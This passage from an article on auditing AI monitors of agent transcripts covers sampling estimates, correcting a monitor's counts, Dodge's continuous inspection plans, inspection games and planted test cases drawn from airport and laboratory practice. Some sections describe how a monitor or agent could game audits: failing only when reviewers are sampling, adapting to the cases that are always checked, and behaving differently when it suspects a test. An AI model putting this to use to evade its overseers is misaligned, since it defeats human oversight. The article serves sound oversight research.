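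Dividing the transcripts into groups still makes the estimate more precise. The true number of harmful transcripts that never reached Ruth is 60. If the auditors had drawn their 2,100 additional transcripts at random from everything outside her queue, their estimate of that number would have had a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of 53. With the samples in the table, the standard error is 33. Neither estimate is precise, and either sample takes 700 hours to read at 20 minutes a transcript, or 70 hours a week.

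### Where to read more heavily

A fixed number of readings gives the most precise estimate when they are divided in proportion to each group's size multiplied by √(h(1 − h)), where h is the harmful share of the group. Of the 2,100 readings, about 220 would go to discarded flags, 490 to cases near the threshold and 1,390 to low scores. But the company would need to know h in advance, and the audit is meant to estimate h. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, reject the method for this reason. They instead divide the readings in proportion to group size. That alone would barely improve the estimate at Ruth's company, because 95% of the readings would go to low scores and the standard error would again be about 53.

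They gain precision within the groups instead, by giving cases that look likely to be errors a higher chance of selection and then weighting each selected case by the inverse of that chance. On one set of handwritten digit images, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, this reduced the estimate's mean squared error to about a ninth of that from random sampling with the same 100 labels. Gains on other data were often much smaller, and on two datasets, selecting by score without groups did better at some sample sizes. The method can also fail if the scores point to the wrong cases.

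That is a danger with monitors, because the obvious score to use is the monitor's own. A harmful transcript that the monitor scored at 3 would have almost no chance of selection, but would count as thousands of misses if the auditors drew it. The company can limit this by giving every transcript a minimum chance of selection, such as one in 500, whatever its score.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used groups and weights on a task close to Ruth's. AI scanners read agents' transcripts from standard tests of ability and flagged flaws in the tests, such as an answer left where the agent could find it. People then graded samples of flagged and unflagged transcripts, aiming for 25 of each per test. With GPT-5.4 as the scanner, the estimated catch rate was 70% for leaked answers (95% interval 58% to 84%) and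 74% for broken tools, with a much wider interval of 42% to 100%.

Mohl and colleagues calculated that a useful estimate requires about 100 confirmed flaws. If one transcript in ten has a flaw, people would have to read about 1,000 random transcripts to find that many. Reading a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the others made this easier, but the researchers still had trouble reaching 100. Their graders could also see the scanners' output, which may have biased the grades towards it and made the scanners look better.

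### What lawyers found in the discard pile

Lawyers in the United States have argued for years about how to audit software that sorts documents before people read them. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over its relevant documents. Software ranks millions of documents by likely relevance, people read the highest-ranked ones, and nobody reads the rest. In an elusion test, auditors sample the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed.

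*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, shows how misleading this test can be on its own. In its invented example, reviewers have marked 250,000 documents relevant and 750,000 irrelevant, and left 4 million unread. A sample of 2,000 unread documents contains 40 relevant ones, which suggests 80,000 among the 4 million. The search therefore seems to have found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76%.

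An expert then checks 500 documents the reviewers accepted and 500 they rejected, and finds that 450 of the accepted documents and 200 of the rejected ones are relevant. If these rates hold for all the reviewers' decisions, they correctly accepted 225,000 relevant documents and wrongly rejected 300,000. The search found 225,000 of the 605,000 relevant documents, or 37%.

Ruth's dismissed flags are like those 750,000 rejected documents. The audit of her company accepted her verdicts on all 400 cases in her queue. If a second reader found that she had closed 20 of the 140 harmful cases as harmless, the share of harm that people acted on would drop from 74% to 63%.

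Large gaps also occur in practice. An ACEDS article cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion test gave a catch rate of 100%, while an expert's blind reading of a random sample of all the documents gave 64%. In a 2024 comparison, the elusion method overstated the catch rate by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. Both sources involve people with a stake in the argument. The article's author has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, and Maura Grossman, one of the researchers behind the 2024 comparison, had helped design the alternative.

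That alternative comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). The court told each side to draw 500 documents that its reviewers had accepted, 500 that they had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded. A lawyer who knew the case then had to read all 3,000 mixed together, without knowing which group a document came from or what anyone had decided about it. An AI monitor's auditors could work the same way, with the monitor's scores, flags and summaries hidden.

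The court considered an estimated catch rate of 70% to 80% consistent with an adequate review, but did not treat that figure as sufficient on its own. The parties must also ask whether the missed documents are important or only repeat what the search had already found. That question matters even more for monitors, because missing a single theft of the company's most sensitive files is unacceptable, even if missing 20 borrowed passwords may be acceptable.

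Courts also limit how many documents must be read. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), had the parties read 300 accepted documents and use the result to choose how many rejected ones to read. The second sample had to be large enough for a margin of error of three percentage points, but could not exceed 2,500 documents, even if that margin required more. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* suggests checking a set of search terms with a sample of 400 included and 6,000 excluded documents. It warns that when relevant documents are extremely rare, there may be no practical sample size that gives a useful margin, and lawyers must look for other kinds of evidence. In the ACEDS example, 12% of the documents were relevant, while 0.2% of the transcripts at Ruth's company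 are harmful.

### Correcting the monitor's own counts

A monitor reads far more than people can, so it is tempting to use its counts and correct them for its known errors. Suppose the monitor flags a share m of all transcripts. Its catch rate is s, its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless transcripts it flags) is a, and the unknown base rate is h. Its flags consist of harmful transcripts it caught and harmless ones it flagged by mistake:

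m = s·h + a·(1 − h).

Solving for h gives

h = (m − a)/(s − a).

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for AI models that grade other models' answers. People estimate s and a by labelling a sample of cases, and the monitor supplies m.

Ruth's monitor flags 1.6% of transcripts, catches 80% of the harmful ones and flags 1.44% of the harmless ones. The formula correctly gives a base rate of 0.2%, but only because these inputs are exact. Its numerator is the difference between 1.6% and 1.44%, which is only 0.16 percentage points. If people had estimated the false-alarm rate from 1,000 harmless transcripts, it could easily be off by 0.7 percentage points, and the corrected base rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 1.1%. Labelling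 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and counting the harmful ones would give an estimate with less than a third of the standard error, without using the monitor's counts.

The correction is more useful when the thing being counted is common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. An AI model compared 65,704 pairs of points. On 164 pairs with known answers, it had correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If such a model labelled 5% of pairs as similar, the corrected share would be about 2.2%. The correction assumes that the model's error rates are the same on all the pairs as on the 164.

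Even for common events, correction may not be worthwhile. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, examined seven AI judges on data from a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for its corrected counts to be more precise than the human labels alone. On an easier set of comparisons, a judge was accurate enough.

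Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to combine the two sources. In its simplest form, it takes the rate at which the monitor flags all transcripts and corrects it by the average error that people found in a labelled sample. Suppose people label 2,000 random transcripts and find harm in 0.2% of them, while the monitor flagged 1.5% of the same transcripts. The monitor's rate was 1.3 percentage points too high, so if it flags 1.6% of all transcripts, the estimated rate of harm is 0.3%.

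A refined version, called PPI++, starts from the human count and adjusts it only as far as the monitor deserves:

estimate = human count + λ × (monitor's share overall − monitor's share in the sample).

Here λ is a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. For Ruth's monitor, the best value is about 0.1, since only a tenth of its flags are right. The estimate is then 0.2% + 0.1 × 0.1%, or 0.21%. This is safer than the simple form, but it adds only about as much precision as labelling another 170 transcripts on top of the 2,000. Using the monitor's scores to choose which transcripts to read helps more.

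### When the correction fails

Both methods can give wrong estimates if the company reuses old labels. Lee and colleagues showed that prediction-powered inference is biased if the base rate has changed since people labelled the sample, while the Rogan–Gladen formula still works as long as the monitor's catch rate and false-alarm rate are the same. Suppose the base rate at Ruth's company rises from 0.2% to 2%. The monitor then flags about 3.0% of transcripts, and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 2%. With the old labels, simple prediction-powered inference gives 1.6%, and the refined version gives 0.34% because it relies mostly on an out-of-date human count.

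The error rates may not stay the same either. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's value of s − a, which measures how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Using the same error rates for both models can make the better one appear worse with high confidence. Mistakes in those rates distort the result more when s − a is small, because the formula divides by s − a.

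A new agent could cause the same trouble for Ruth's company. Suppose it does harm in 0.4% of transcripts, twice as often as the old one, but in ways that the monitor catches only 40% of the time, half as often as before. The monitor would still flag 1.6% of transcripts, so the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old rates would still give a base rate of 0.2%, half the true rate.

### Earning the right to check less

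In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, proposed a way to adjust the amount of checking on a production line to what the inspectors find. A Bell paper, *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), describes the procedure:

1. Check every item until i in a row are free of defects.
2. Then check only a fraction f of the items.
3. After finding a defect, go back to checking every item.

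According to *Acceptance sampling of discrete continuous processes*, the aim is to keep defective items to a small share of those that leave the line. For Ruth, an item could be a case in her queue, and a defect could be a summary that the transcript contradicts. When she finds such a summary, she corrects it.

Let p be the share of summaries that are wrong and q = 1 − p the share that are right. While Ruth checks everything, the average number of cases she needs to get i clean ones in a row is

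u = (1 − q^i)/(p·q^i).

While she samples, she needs 1/p checks on average to find an error, and each check uses up 1/f cases, so the sampling lasts for

v = 1/(f·p)

cases. One full cycle has u + v cases, and she checks u + f·v of them. The share she checks in the long run is therefore

(u + f·v)/(u + v),

which simplifies to f/(f + (1 − f)·q^i). The table uses f = 5%, so that Ruth reads one transcript in 20 while sampling.

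| Wrong summaries | Share checked, i = 1 | Share checked, i = 50 | Errors passed, i = 1 | Errors passed, i = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5.0% | 8% | 0.95% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 5.1% | 13% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 5.2% | 41% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 91% | 9.4% | 0.9% |

With i = 50, Ruth reads nearly everything when the monitor is bad and very little when it is good. The share of all cases that pass with an uncorrected error peaks at about 3%, when about 5% of summaries are wrong. With i = 1, she starts sampling after a single clean spot check. She then reads about one transcript in 20 whether the monitor is wrong 1% or 10% of the time.

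Deferring after a spot check is even worse, because f is then zero. Once Ruth has seen one clean case and stopped reading, she can't find an error that would make her start reading again.

The plan responds slowly, though. If the share of wrong summaries jumped from 1% to 10% while Ruth was sampling, she would find an error only after 200 cases on average. At 40 cases a week, that would take five weeks, and about 19 wrong summaries would get past her in that time. The plan also can't control rare misses. One in 2,460 unflagged transcripts is harmful, so she would get 50 clean ones in a row 98% of the time. She would end up checking about 5% of unflagged transcripts even if the monitor missed twice as many harmful ones.

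### What Dodge's plan assumes

The most important assumption is that the reviewer recognises every error. If Ruth notices only half of them, a monitor that is wrong 10% of the time seems to be wrong 5% of the time, so she checks 41% of cases instead of 91%. She also misses half the errors in the cases she checks. Wrong summaries then pass in 8.0% of all cases instead of 0.9%. If she notices only a fifth of errors, she checks 13% of cases, and wrong summaries pass in 9.7% of all cases.

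The calculation also assumes that the production process is stable. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as each item having the same probability of being defective, independent of the others. An AI monitor's errors are unlikely to meet that definition. A monitor that misreads one ticket format may produce 30 wrong summaries in a week and then none for a month.

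Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit on defects without this assumption, but the limit is higher than Dodge's. In the worst case, every summary is right while Ruth checks everything and wrong while she samples. She reads 50 clean cases, switches to reading one in 20, and on average finds an error on the 20th case after that. By then, she has missed 19 wrong summaries in a cycle of 70 cases, or 27%, compared with 3% for a stable monitor.

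A monitor is unlikely to fail in this pattern by chance, but someone who knew when Ruth was sampling could produce it deliberately. A company that uses the plan should therefore keep the sampling times from anyone whose work it is checking.

### Rereading negatives and waiting for misses

Medical screening has the same problem of checking cases already declared clear. Before reporting results, US laboratories that examine cervical smears must re-examine at least 10% of the cases their staff judged negative, under federal rules published on eCFR. The selection must include random cases and patients with a higher than average probability of cancer. This rule applies to slides that people have read. Laboratories that use automated screening devices must follow the manufacturer's instructions and any other applicable rules.

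A random 10% sample would contain only about a tenth of the missed cases, so it is better for measuring the miss rate than for finding every missed patient. Adding high-risk patients to the sample finds more misses. A company could likewise add transcripts from agents with access to sensitive systems to its random sample of unflagged transcripts, provided it weighted the two parts separately.

When a patient turns out to have cancer or a severe precancerous change, the rules also require the laboratory to review any negative slides it still has from the patient's previous five years. Similarly, a company that discovers a harmful transcript could reread the same agent's earlier unflagged transcripts. This might find misses that a random sample would almost never include. But the company shouldn't count them as if a random sample had found them, because it looked where it already suspected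 trouble.

In breast screening, some misses come to light without anyone rereading the images. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening failed to detect them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, used them to test AI triage in the Swedish MASAI trial. An AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each woman's images, as Lund University explains, and the AI marked suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every woman's images without AI.

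HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a trial of 105,934 women, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without. That is about 82 women compared with 93. The trial was designed to show that AI triage was not meaningfully worse, and it did. The catch rate with AI was significantly higher than the control group's 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, epocrates reports. Earlier results showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Kohli's *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (2026).

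This is much stronger evidence than a spot check, because it includes women whom the AI considered low-risk and compares them with a random control group. A company could copy the design by randomly assigning agents' runs to two triage systems and comparing how much missed harm was discovered over the next six months. The company would need a great many runs, since the trial took more than 100,000 women to compare 82 cancers with 93. The harm would also have to be discoverable later. A growing cancer usually causes symptoms, but an agent that quietly copied a file might never be discovered under either system.

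### How often to audit

An audit result gets less reliable with age, and each new audit costs time. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines, analysed in 1970 how often a supervisor should look under these conditions. A simplified version of the problem shows the trade-off. Suppose an audit costs C hours and the company repeats it every T weeks. The monitor develops a serious fault r times a week on average, and each week with an undetected fault costs L hours. A fault lasts on average half an interval before the next audit finds it, so the total cost per week is roughly

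C/T + r·L·T/2,

which is lowest when

T = √(2C/(r·L)).

If an audit takes 20 hours, a fault appears about once in 50 weeks and an undetected fault wastes 10 hours a week, the company should audit every 14 weeks. If the fault wastes 40 hours a week, it should audit every 7 weeks. A fault that wastes four times as many hours justifies auditing only twice as often. Both intervals depend on every audit finding the fault. If audits often miss it, each one is worth less, and the company may gain more from better auditors than from more frequent audits.

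The interval between audits also determines how much work a failed audit creates. When a US laboratory tests a control sample with a known result and the test fails, it must evaluate all patient results from that run and any others since the last acceptable run. If a company followed the same principle, a failed audit 14 weeks after the last acceptable one would cast doubt on 14 weeks of triage, or about 140,000 transcripts at Ruth's company.

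Whatever the calendar says, the company should also audit again whenever it replaces the agent or changes the monitor's model, instructions or threshold.

When only the monitor changes, the company can start by running the old and new monitors on the same 10,000 transcripts and reading only those on which they disagree. If the new monitor flags 60 that the old one doesn't, 5 of them harmful, and the old one flags 40 that the new one doesn't, 2 of them harmful, then the new monitor catches 3 more harmful transcripts. Reading these 100 transcripts is enough to compare the monitors, because harmful transcripts that both caught or both missed don't affect the difference. To learn what both missed, the company still needs to read a sample of transcripts that neither flagged.

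### When the audited party can adapt

So far we have assumed that the audit doesn't affect the chance of an error. That may be wrong if somebody benefits from passing the audit. A monitor's supplier might tune it to the kinds of case that a customer always checks. A reviewer who knows that a colleague rereads the first ten cases on Monday might take more care with those. An agent could also adapt, without intending to, if the company trained it on audit results.

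Game theorists study such situations as inspection games, which they first applied to arms-control treaties in the 1960s. Suppose someone gains G by breaking a rule undetected and loses P if caught. Auditors read a random share r of the cases and recognise a share d of the violations they read. Breaking the rule then pays on average if

(1 − r·d)·G > r·d·P,

so the company can deter it only by making r·d at least G/(G + P). If getting caught costs nine times what a violation gains, auditors must detect 10% of violations. Perfect auditors would have to read 10% of cases, and auditors who recognise half the violations would have to read 20%. If they recognise fewer than 10%, even reading everything isn't enough. These numbers apply to people and companies that weigh costs and benefits, and it is unclear how well they describe an AI agent.

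The result depends on auditors choosing cases unpredictably. If they always read the same 10% of cases, anyone who knows which ones can follow the rule on those and break it on the rest. The company can announce what share it audits, which may help deter violations, but it should draw the cases at random after the work is finished.

A company that decides week by week whether to audit will stop once violations become rare, because auditing then seems like a waste of time, and breaking the rule becomes worthwhile again. In the standard game, neither side can settle on a fixed choice, and some violations continue. The company does better if it commits to an audit rate in advance and keeps to it even after a long run of clean results, when Ruth would be most inclined to stop.

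## Do planted test cases and other measures keep reviewers attentive?

Every audit plan needs reviewers who recognise an error when they see one. A company can test its reviewers by mixing planted cases, which have known answers, into their real work. Airports and medical laboratories have long used such tests. Their experience suggests that planted cases measure attention fairly well as long as people can't tell them from real ones, but there is much less evidence that they improve it. Other measures usually help only partly, and some lead reviewers to reject good work.

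### What 59 planted cases can show

Suppose Ruth's company writes 59 harmful transcripts and mixes them in with those its agents produce. The monitor flags all 59, the filter passes them on, and Ruth escalates every one. If the whole process missed 5% of such cases on average, the chance of this happening would be

0.95^59 = 4.8%,

just under the usual 5% cutoff. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate for cases like them is below 5%. If one gets through, the company needs 93 planted cases to support the same claim, and if two get through, it needs 124.

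The formula is the same as for clean spot checks, but planted cases avoid two problems with sampling real ones. First, harm is so rare that a random sample would need about 29,500 of the company's transcripts to include 59 harmful ones, and reading them would take nearly 10,000 hours. Second, an auditor can overlook harm in a real transcript, but the company knows the right answer to a case it wrote itself.

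Planted cases can't show how common real harm is, though, and their results apply only to similar cases. The monitor at Ruth's company catches 93% of the misused passwords and 40% of the false test reports. Misused passwords make up three quarters of the real harm, and false test reports make up the rest. If misused passwords made up nine tenths of the planted cases, perhaps because they are easier to write, the monitor would catch 88% of the planted cases but only 80% of the real ones. The company could correct for that difference if it knew the real mix, but not for a kind of harm that nobody thought to plant.

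A reviewer who escalated everything would also catch all 59, so the company should plant some harmless cases as well.

The result also depends on where the company plants the cases. Suppose it puts 100 among the agents' transcripts. The monitor flags 80, the filter passes on 70 of those, and Ruth escalates 49, so the whole process catches 49%. If the company had put the cases straight into Ruth's queue, it would have learned only that she catches 70% of what she sees. It needs the 49% figure to know how much harm gets through and the 70% figure to know whether Ruth is the weak point.

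The most useful planted case for detecting deference is a harmful transcript with a summary that calls it harmless. If the ticket Ruth left unopened in June had been planted and had been for the wrong server, her agreement with the summary would have shown up as an error.

Somebody has to write the planted test cases, keep them realistic and make sure they do no damage. For example, a flaw planted in a program must never reach customers. Anthropic avoided this risk in its study of command approvals by changing only the text on the screen.

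### Fictitious weapons in real luggage

The idea of planting test cases is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces its basic principles to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who in 1964 discussed people who watch radar screens or inspect factory goods. In the airport version, called threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it was fictitious. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

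Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. Software added a fake threat to the X-ray images of 2.9% of the bags. To check whether screeners' scores on the planted images reflected their ability to detect real threats, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags.

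Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught only 79% of the covert items, a smaller share than of the planted images. Buser and colleagues warn that someone who finds 90% of planted threats shouldn't be expected to find 90% of real ones, which are harder on average. Planted images are therefore better for comparing people, or tracking them over time, than for estimating the share of real threats they miss.

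Comparing individual reviewers reliably takes many planted cases. About 100 planted images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. For decisions with consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. If Ruth's company planted cases at the airport's rate, she would see about one a week and need more than a year and a half to reach 100. A company with few reviewers should probably pool their results to judge the process rather than rank the reviewers.

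Scores at the airport rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of the set each year. The researchers couldn't separate the two explanations.

Screeners can also spot a planted image because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, measured how much this matters by having 83 screeners search 600 such images with and without the planted threat. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimate that without these flaws, the airport's miss rate on planted images would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. This distortion is small, but it could be larger for transcripts,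 because an invented transcript may differ from a real one in many more ways. A company could measure this by having some reviewers judge which transcripts look invented, then checking whether other reviewers catch those more often.

More worryingly, planting can lead screeners to dismiss real threats. A screener who presses the button and learns that the threat isn't fictitious should search the bag. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who have only seen planted threats may instead assume that the bag is safe. Ruth could make the same mistake if nearly every serious case she had seen turned out to be a test. The researchers recommend frequent covert tests with real objects, so that screeners expect threats that don't come from the software.

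### Covert tests that people saw coming

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses both methods, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found problems with both. According to GAO's *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016), nearly 14% of airports reported no results from planted images in 2013. Staff had turned off the planting software on some new X-ray machines for an extended period because it wasn't compatible with them. TSA also didn't analyse the results nationally.

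TSA had local staff run its covert tests by sending role players through checkpoints with prohibited items. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse. TSA concluded that the earlier results had probably overstated the screeners' performance. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding role players the screeners wouldn't recognise.

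The problem remained three years later. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) compared tests run by local staff with the same tests run by a headquarters team. At checkpoints, screeners caught more of the local staff's items, and the gap was larger than TSA allowed. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener said people often knew about a test because the local staff always used the same bag.

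One of TSA's headquarters offices used a better method. It tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because it had no reliable way to stop news of the tests from spreading. A small review team would have the same problem. If Ruth recognises a planted case and mentions it at lunch, her colleagues will look for similar ones that afternoon.

GAO criticized TSA for choosing many of its test scenarios by professional judgment, without using its own risk assessments. Scenarios chosen this way may not resemble real threats, so screeners could do well on them and still miss the weapons that attackers were most likely to carry.

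GAO also found that test results led to few repairs. Since 2015, one office had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a TSA process for fixing them, but by September 2018 the process had formally resolved none. In some cases it took up to seven months to decide who was responsible. TSA's parent department later added deadlines, according to GAO. In 2008, GAO had recommended that TSA record why screeners failed tests. TSA now sorts failures by whether the screener didn't know the procedure, carried it out badly or didn't think it important. Those categories would suit reviewers too. Ruth might miss a planted case because she doesn't know what a ticket should cover, because she misreads it or because she never opens it, and each cause needs a different remedy.

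TSA's detection rates are classified, so outsiders can't use them to judge whether the tests made screeners better. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had got prohibited items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. DHS OIG (2019), the department's inspector general's office, told Congress that it had found persistent problems in its four covert tests since 2014. The inspectors deliberately looked for weaknesses, so their results don't show how often screeners miss ordinary weapons. But years of planted images and local tests had clearly not solved the problem.

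### Test samples in medical laboratories

US medical laboratories have to analyse samples whose true values they don't know, alongside those of their patients, and face sanctions if they do badly. For most analyses, a round consists of five samples, and a laboratory must get at least four right. With so few samples, a laboratory will pass 74% of rounds even if each result has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. Regulators partly compensate for this by requiring several rounds a year and acting on repeated failures.

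Laboratory staff usually know which samples are tests, and the rules require them to treat these like any other sample. A 1985 study suggests that this is hard to ensure. Hansen and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control disguised test samples as patient samples and sent them through methadone clinics to 13 drug-testing laboratories. Each laboratory got between 11% and 94% of its results wrong on samples containing barbiturates. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests.

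Open tests can still be useful because they show what people can do when they try. A laboratory that fails an open test lacks the equipment or skill, while one that passes open tests but fails disguised ones isn't applying the skill it has. A company could give its reviewers both kinds of test. If Ruth catches 90% of harmful cases in an announced test but only 50% of those planted in her queue, she probably doesn't need more training in how to read transcripts.

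### Does planting improve detection or only measure it?

Planting test cases should improve detection, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, and planted cases make them more common. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues reported supporting evidence from a simulated luggage X-ray search in which weapons were rare and people got no feedback on their answers. Short bursts of practice, with frequent weapons and feedback on every answer, reduced misses when people returned to searching for the rare ones. The practice mainly made people more willing to report a weapon, so false alarms also increased.

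That experiment used separate bursts of practice, not a few planted cases spread through ordinary work. No published study seems to have randomly assigned screeners to work with or without planted images and compared how many covert items they caught. The correlation Buser and colleagues found doesn't show that planted images improve detection, because good screeners would do well on both kinds of test even if the planted images had improved nobody's performance. Planted images do measure performance, and they may plausibly improve detection of real threats, but that improvement is unproven.

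Much of the benefit of planted cases may come from the feedback. Ruth rarely learns of her misses, but after a planted case the company can show her the transcript, the line she overlooked and her decision. The company should tell her about her misses in detail, including real ones discovered later. It should avoid congratulating her on every harmless case she closes, because feedback after every case would mostly remind her how rare harm is.

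These effects depend on the share of cases that are planted. Ruth rarely gets feedback if the share is very low, but if it is very high, she spends her day on tests and a suspicious transcript starts to look like a test.

### Counting the flaws that get past both monitors and people

Pistillo and colleagues propose a measure for AI companies called end-to-end detection efficacy. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, across all its agents' activity and report the share that neither the AI monitors nor people identified. The researchers want a US standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to develop a reporting standard that could include this figure.

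They emphasise human reviewers as the last safeguard when monitors fail. Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent transcripts to test two automated checks, Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review, but it did not test the people who work with the output of such systems.

The proposed share needs a more careful definition. Of the 100 cases planted at Ruth's company, the monitor flagged 80 and she escalated 49. If nobody noticed the 20 that the monitor missed, the share that got past both the monitor and Ruth is, taken literally, 20%. But nobody acted on 51 of the 100, because in addition to those 20, the filter dropped 10 that the monitor had flagged and Ruth dismissed 21. A company could report 20% while losing more flaws after the monitor flagged them than the monitor missed. Counting every planted flaw that nobody acted on would fix this.

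A single figure also can't show how much people contribute. At one company, the monitor might catch 95% of the flaws and reviewers might catch none of the rest. At another, the monitor might catch 80% and reviewers might catch three quarters of what it missed. Both companies would report that 5% of flaws got through, but the first would have no protection if its monitor failed. Companies should report results for each step as well as the overall result.

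Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate real detection, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. TSA's experience supports this for people. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest a similar test for important decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to release a model. The company would occasionally submit a flawed proposal from an AI agent and count how often people overrode it. This test would be harder to keep secret, since executives make few such decisions and discuss each one at length.

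### Practising on a system's failures

Training that included failures made people check more in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, but training on one kind of failure may not protect against another. In 2016, Sauer and colleagues trained 45 people to run a simulated industrial process with automation that repaired faults. During training, the automation always worked for some people, while for others it missed faults or diagnosed them wrongly. A week later, everyone encountered both kinds of failure. People who had trained with automation that missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. The differences in trust created by training also disappeared during the test session.

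In a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training people about automation bias and the errors it causes also had mixed results. Trained people followed fewer of the automation's wrong instructions than untrained people did, but overlooked just as many problems that it hadn't reported.

This suggests that Ruth should practise on wrong summaries and on missing flags, and repeat the exercise from time to time. The practice takes some hours of her time and requires known failures, which past audits and planted cases can provide. It could also make her too distrustful. If half the summaries in her training are wrong, she might reopen cases that don't need it, so the company should tell her how common each kind of error is in real work.

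### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Another approach makes people think before they can accept the system's answer. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions of this approach, which they call cognitive forcing, with 199 people. Participants replaced an ingredient to make a meal healthier, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before seeing the advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. All three groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice immediately with an explanation, though they still followed it too often. People gave the worst ratings to the versions that most reduced how often they followed wrong advice. The benefit was greatest for people who generally enjoy demanding thought, so the method may be least useful to the people who need it most.

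In a later study, from 2022, Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional judgment before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a judgment first didn't make them slower, but it seems to have the side effect of making people attached to that judgment.

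Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the monitor is right. Suppose 95 of 100 summaries are correct, and recording her judgment first makes Ruth 10 percentage points less likely to agree with any summary. She would catch 0.5 more errors per 100 cases but overturn 9.5 more correct summaries. That is an improvement only if missing an error does more than 19 times as much harm as overturning a correct summary. To be worthwhile in more cases, forcing must help people tell right summaries from wrong ones, not only make them disagree more.

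Having reviewers form their own judgment first doesn't prevent deference either. In Anthropic's trial, people who had already taken a position still usually switched when the agent disagreed.

Forcing would also add more to Ruth's workload than it did to the radiologists'. They had to look at the X-ray anyway, but she would have to spend 20 minutes reading each transcript instead of a summary. A company could hide the summary in only a random tenth of her cases, so that she read four transcripts a week without help, and compare her verdicts on those with her verdicts on the other 36. If she overturned the monitor in 15% of the cases without summaries and 3% of the others, the summaries would probably be swaying her.

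### Making reviewers accountable

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability on people doing tasks in a simulated cockpit. Those who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. In the 1998 study of airline pilots, those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is weaker evidence that accountability helps, because more careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

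Holding reviewers accountable takes little effort, and what they must account for probably matters most. If Ruth's manager asks only how many cases she closed, she has a reason to trust the summaries. She would have a reason to open the tickets if the manager picked two closed cases a week and asked which evidence she had examined.

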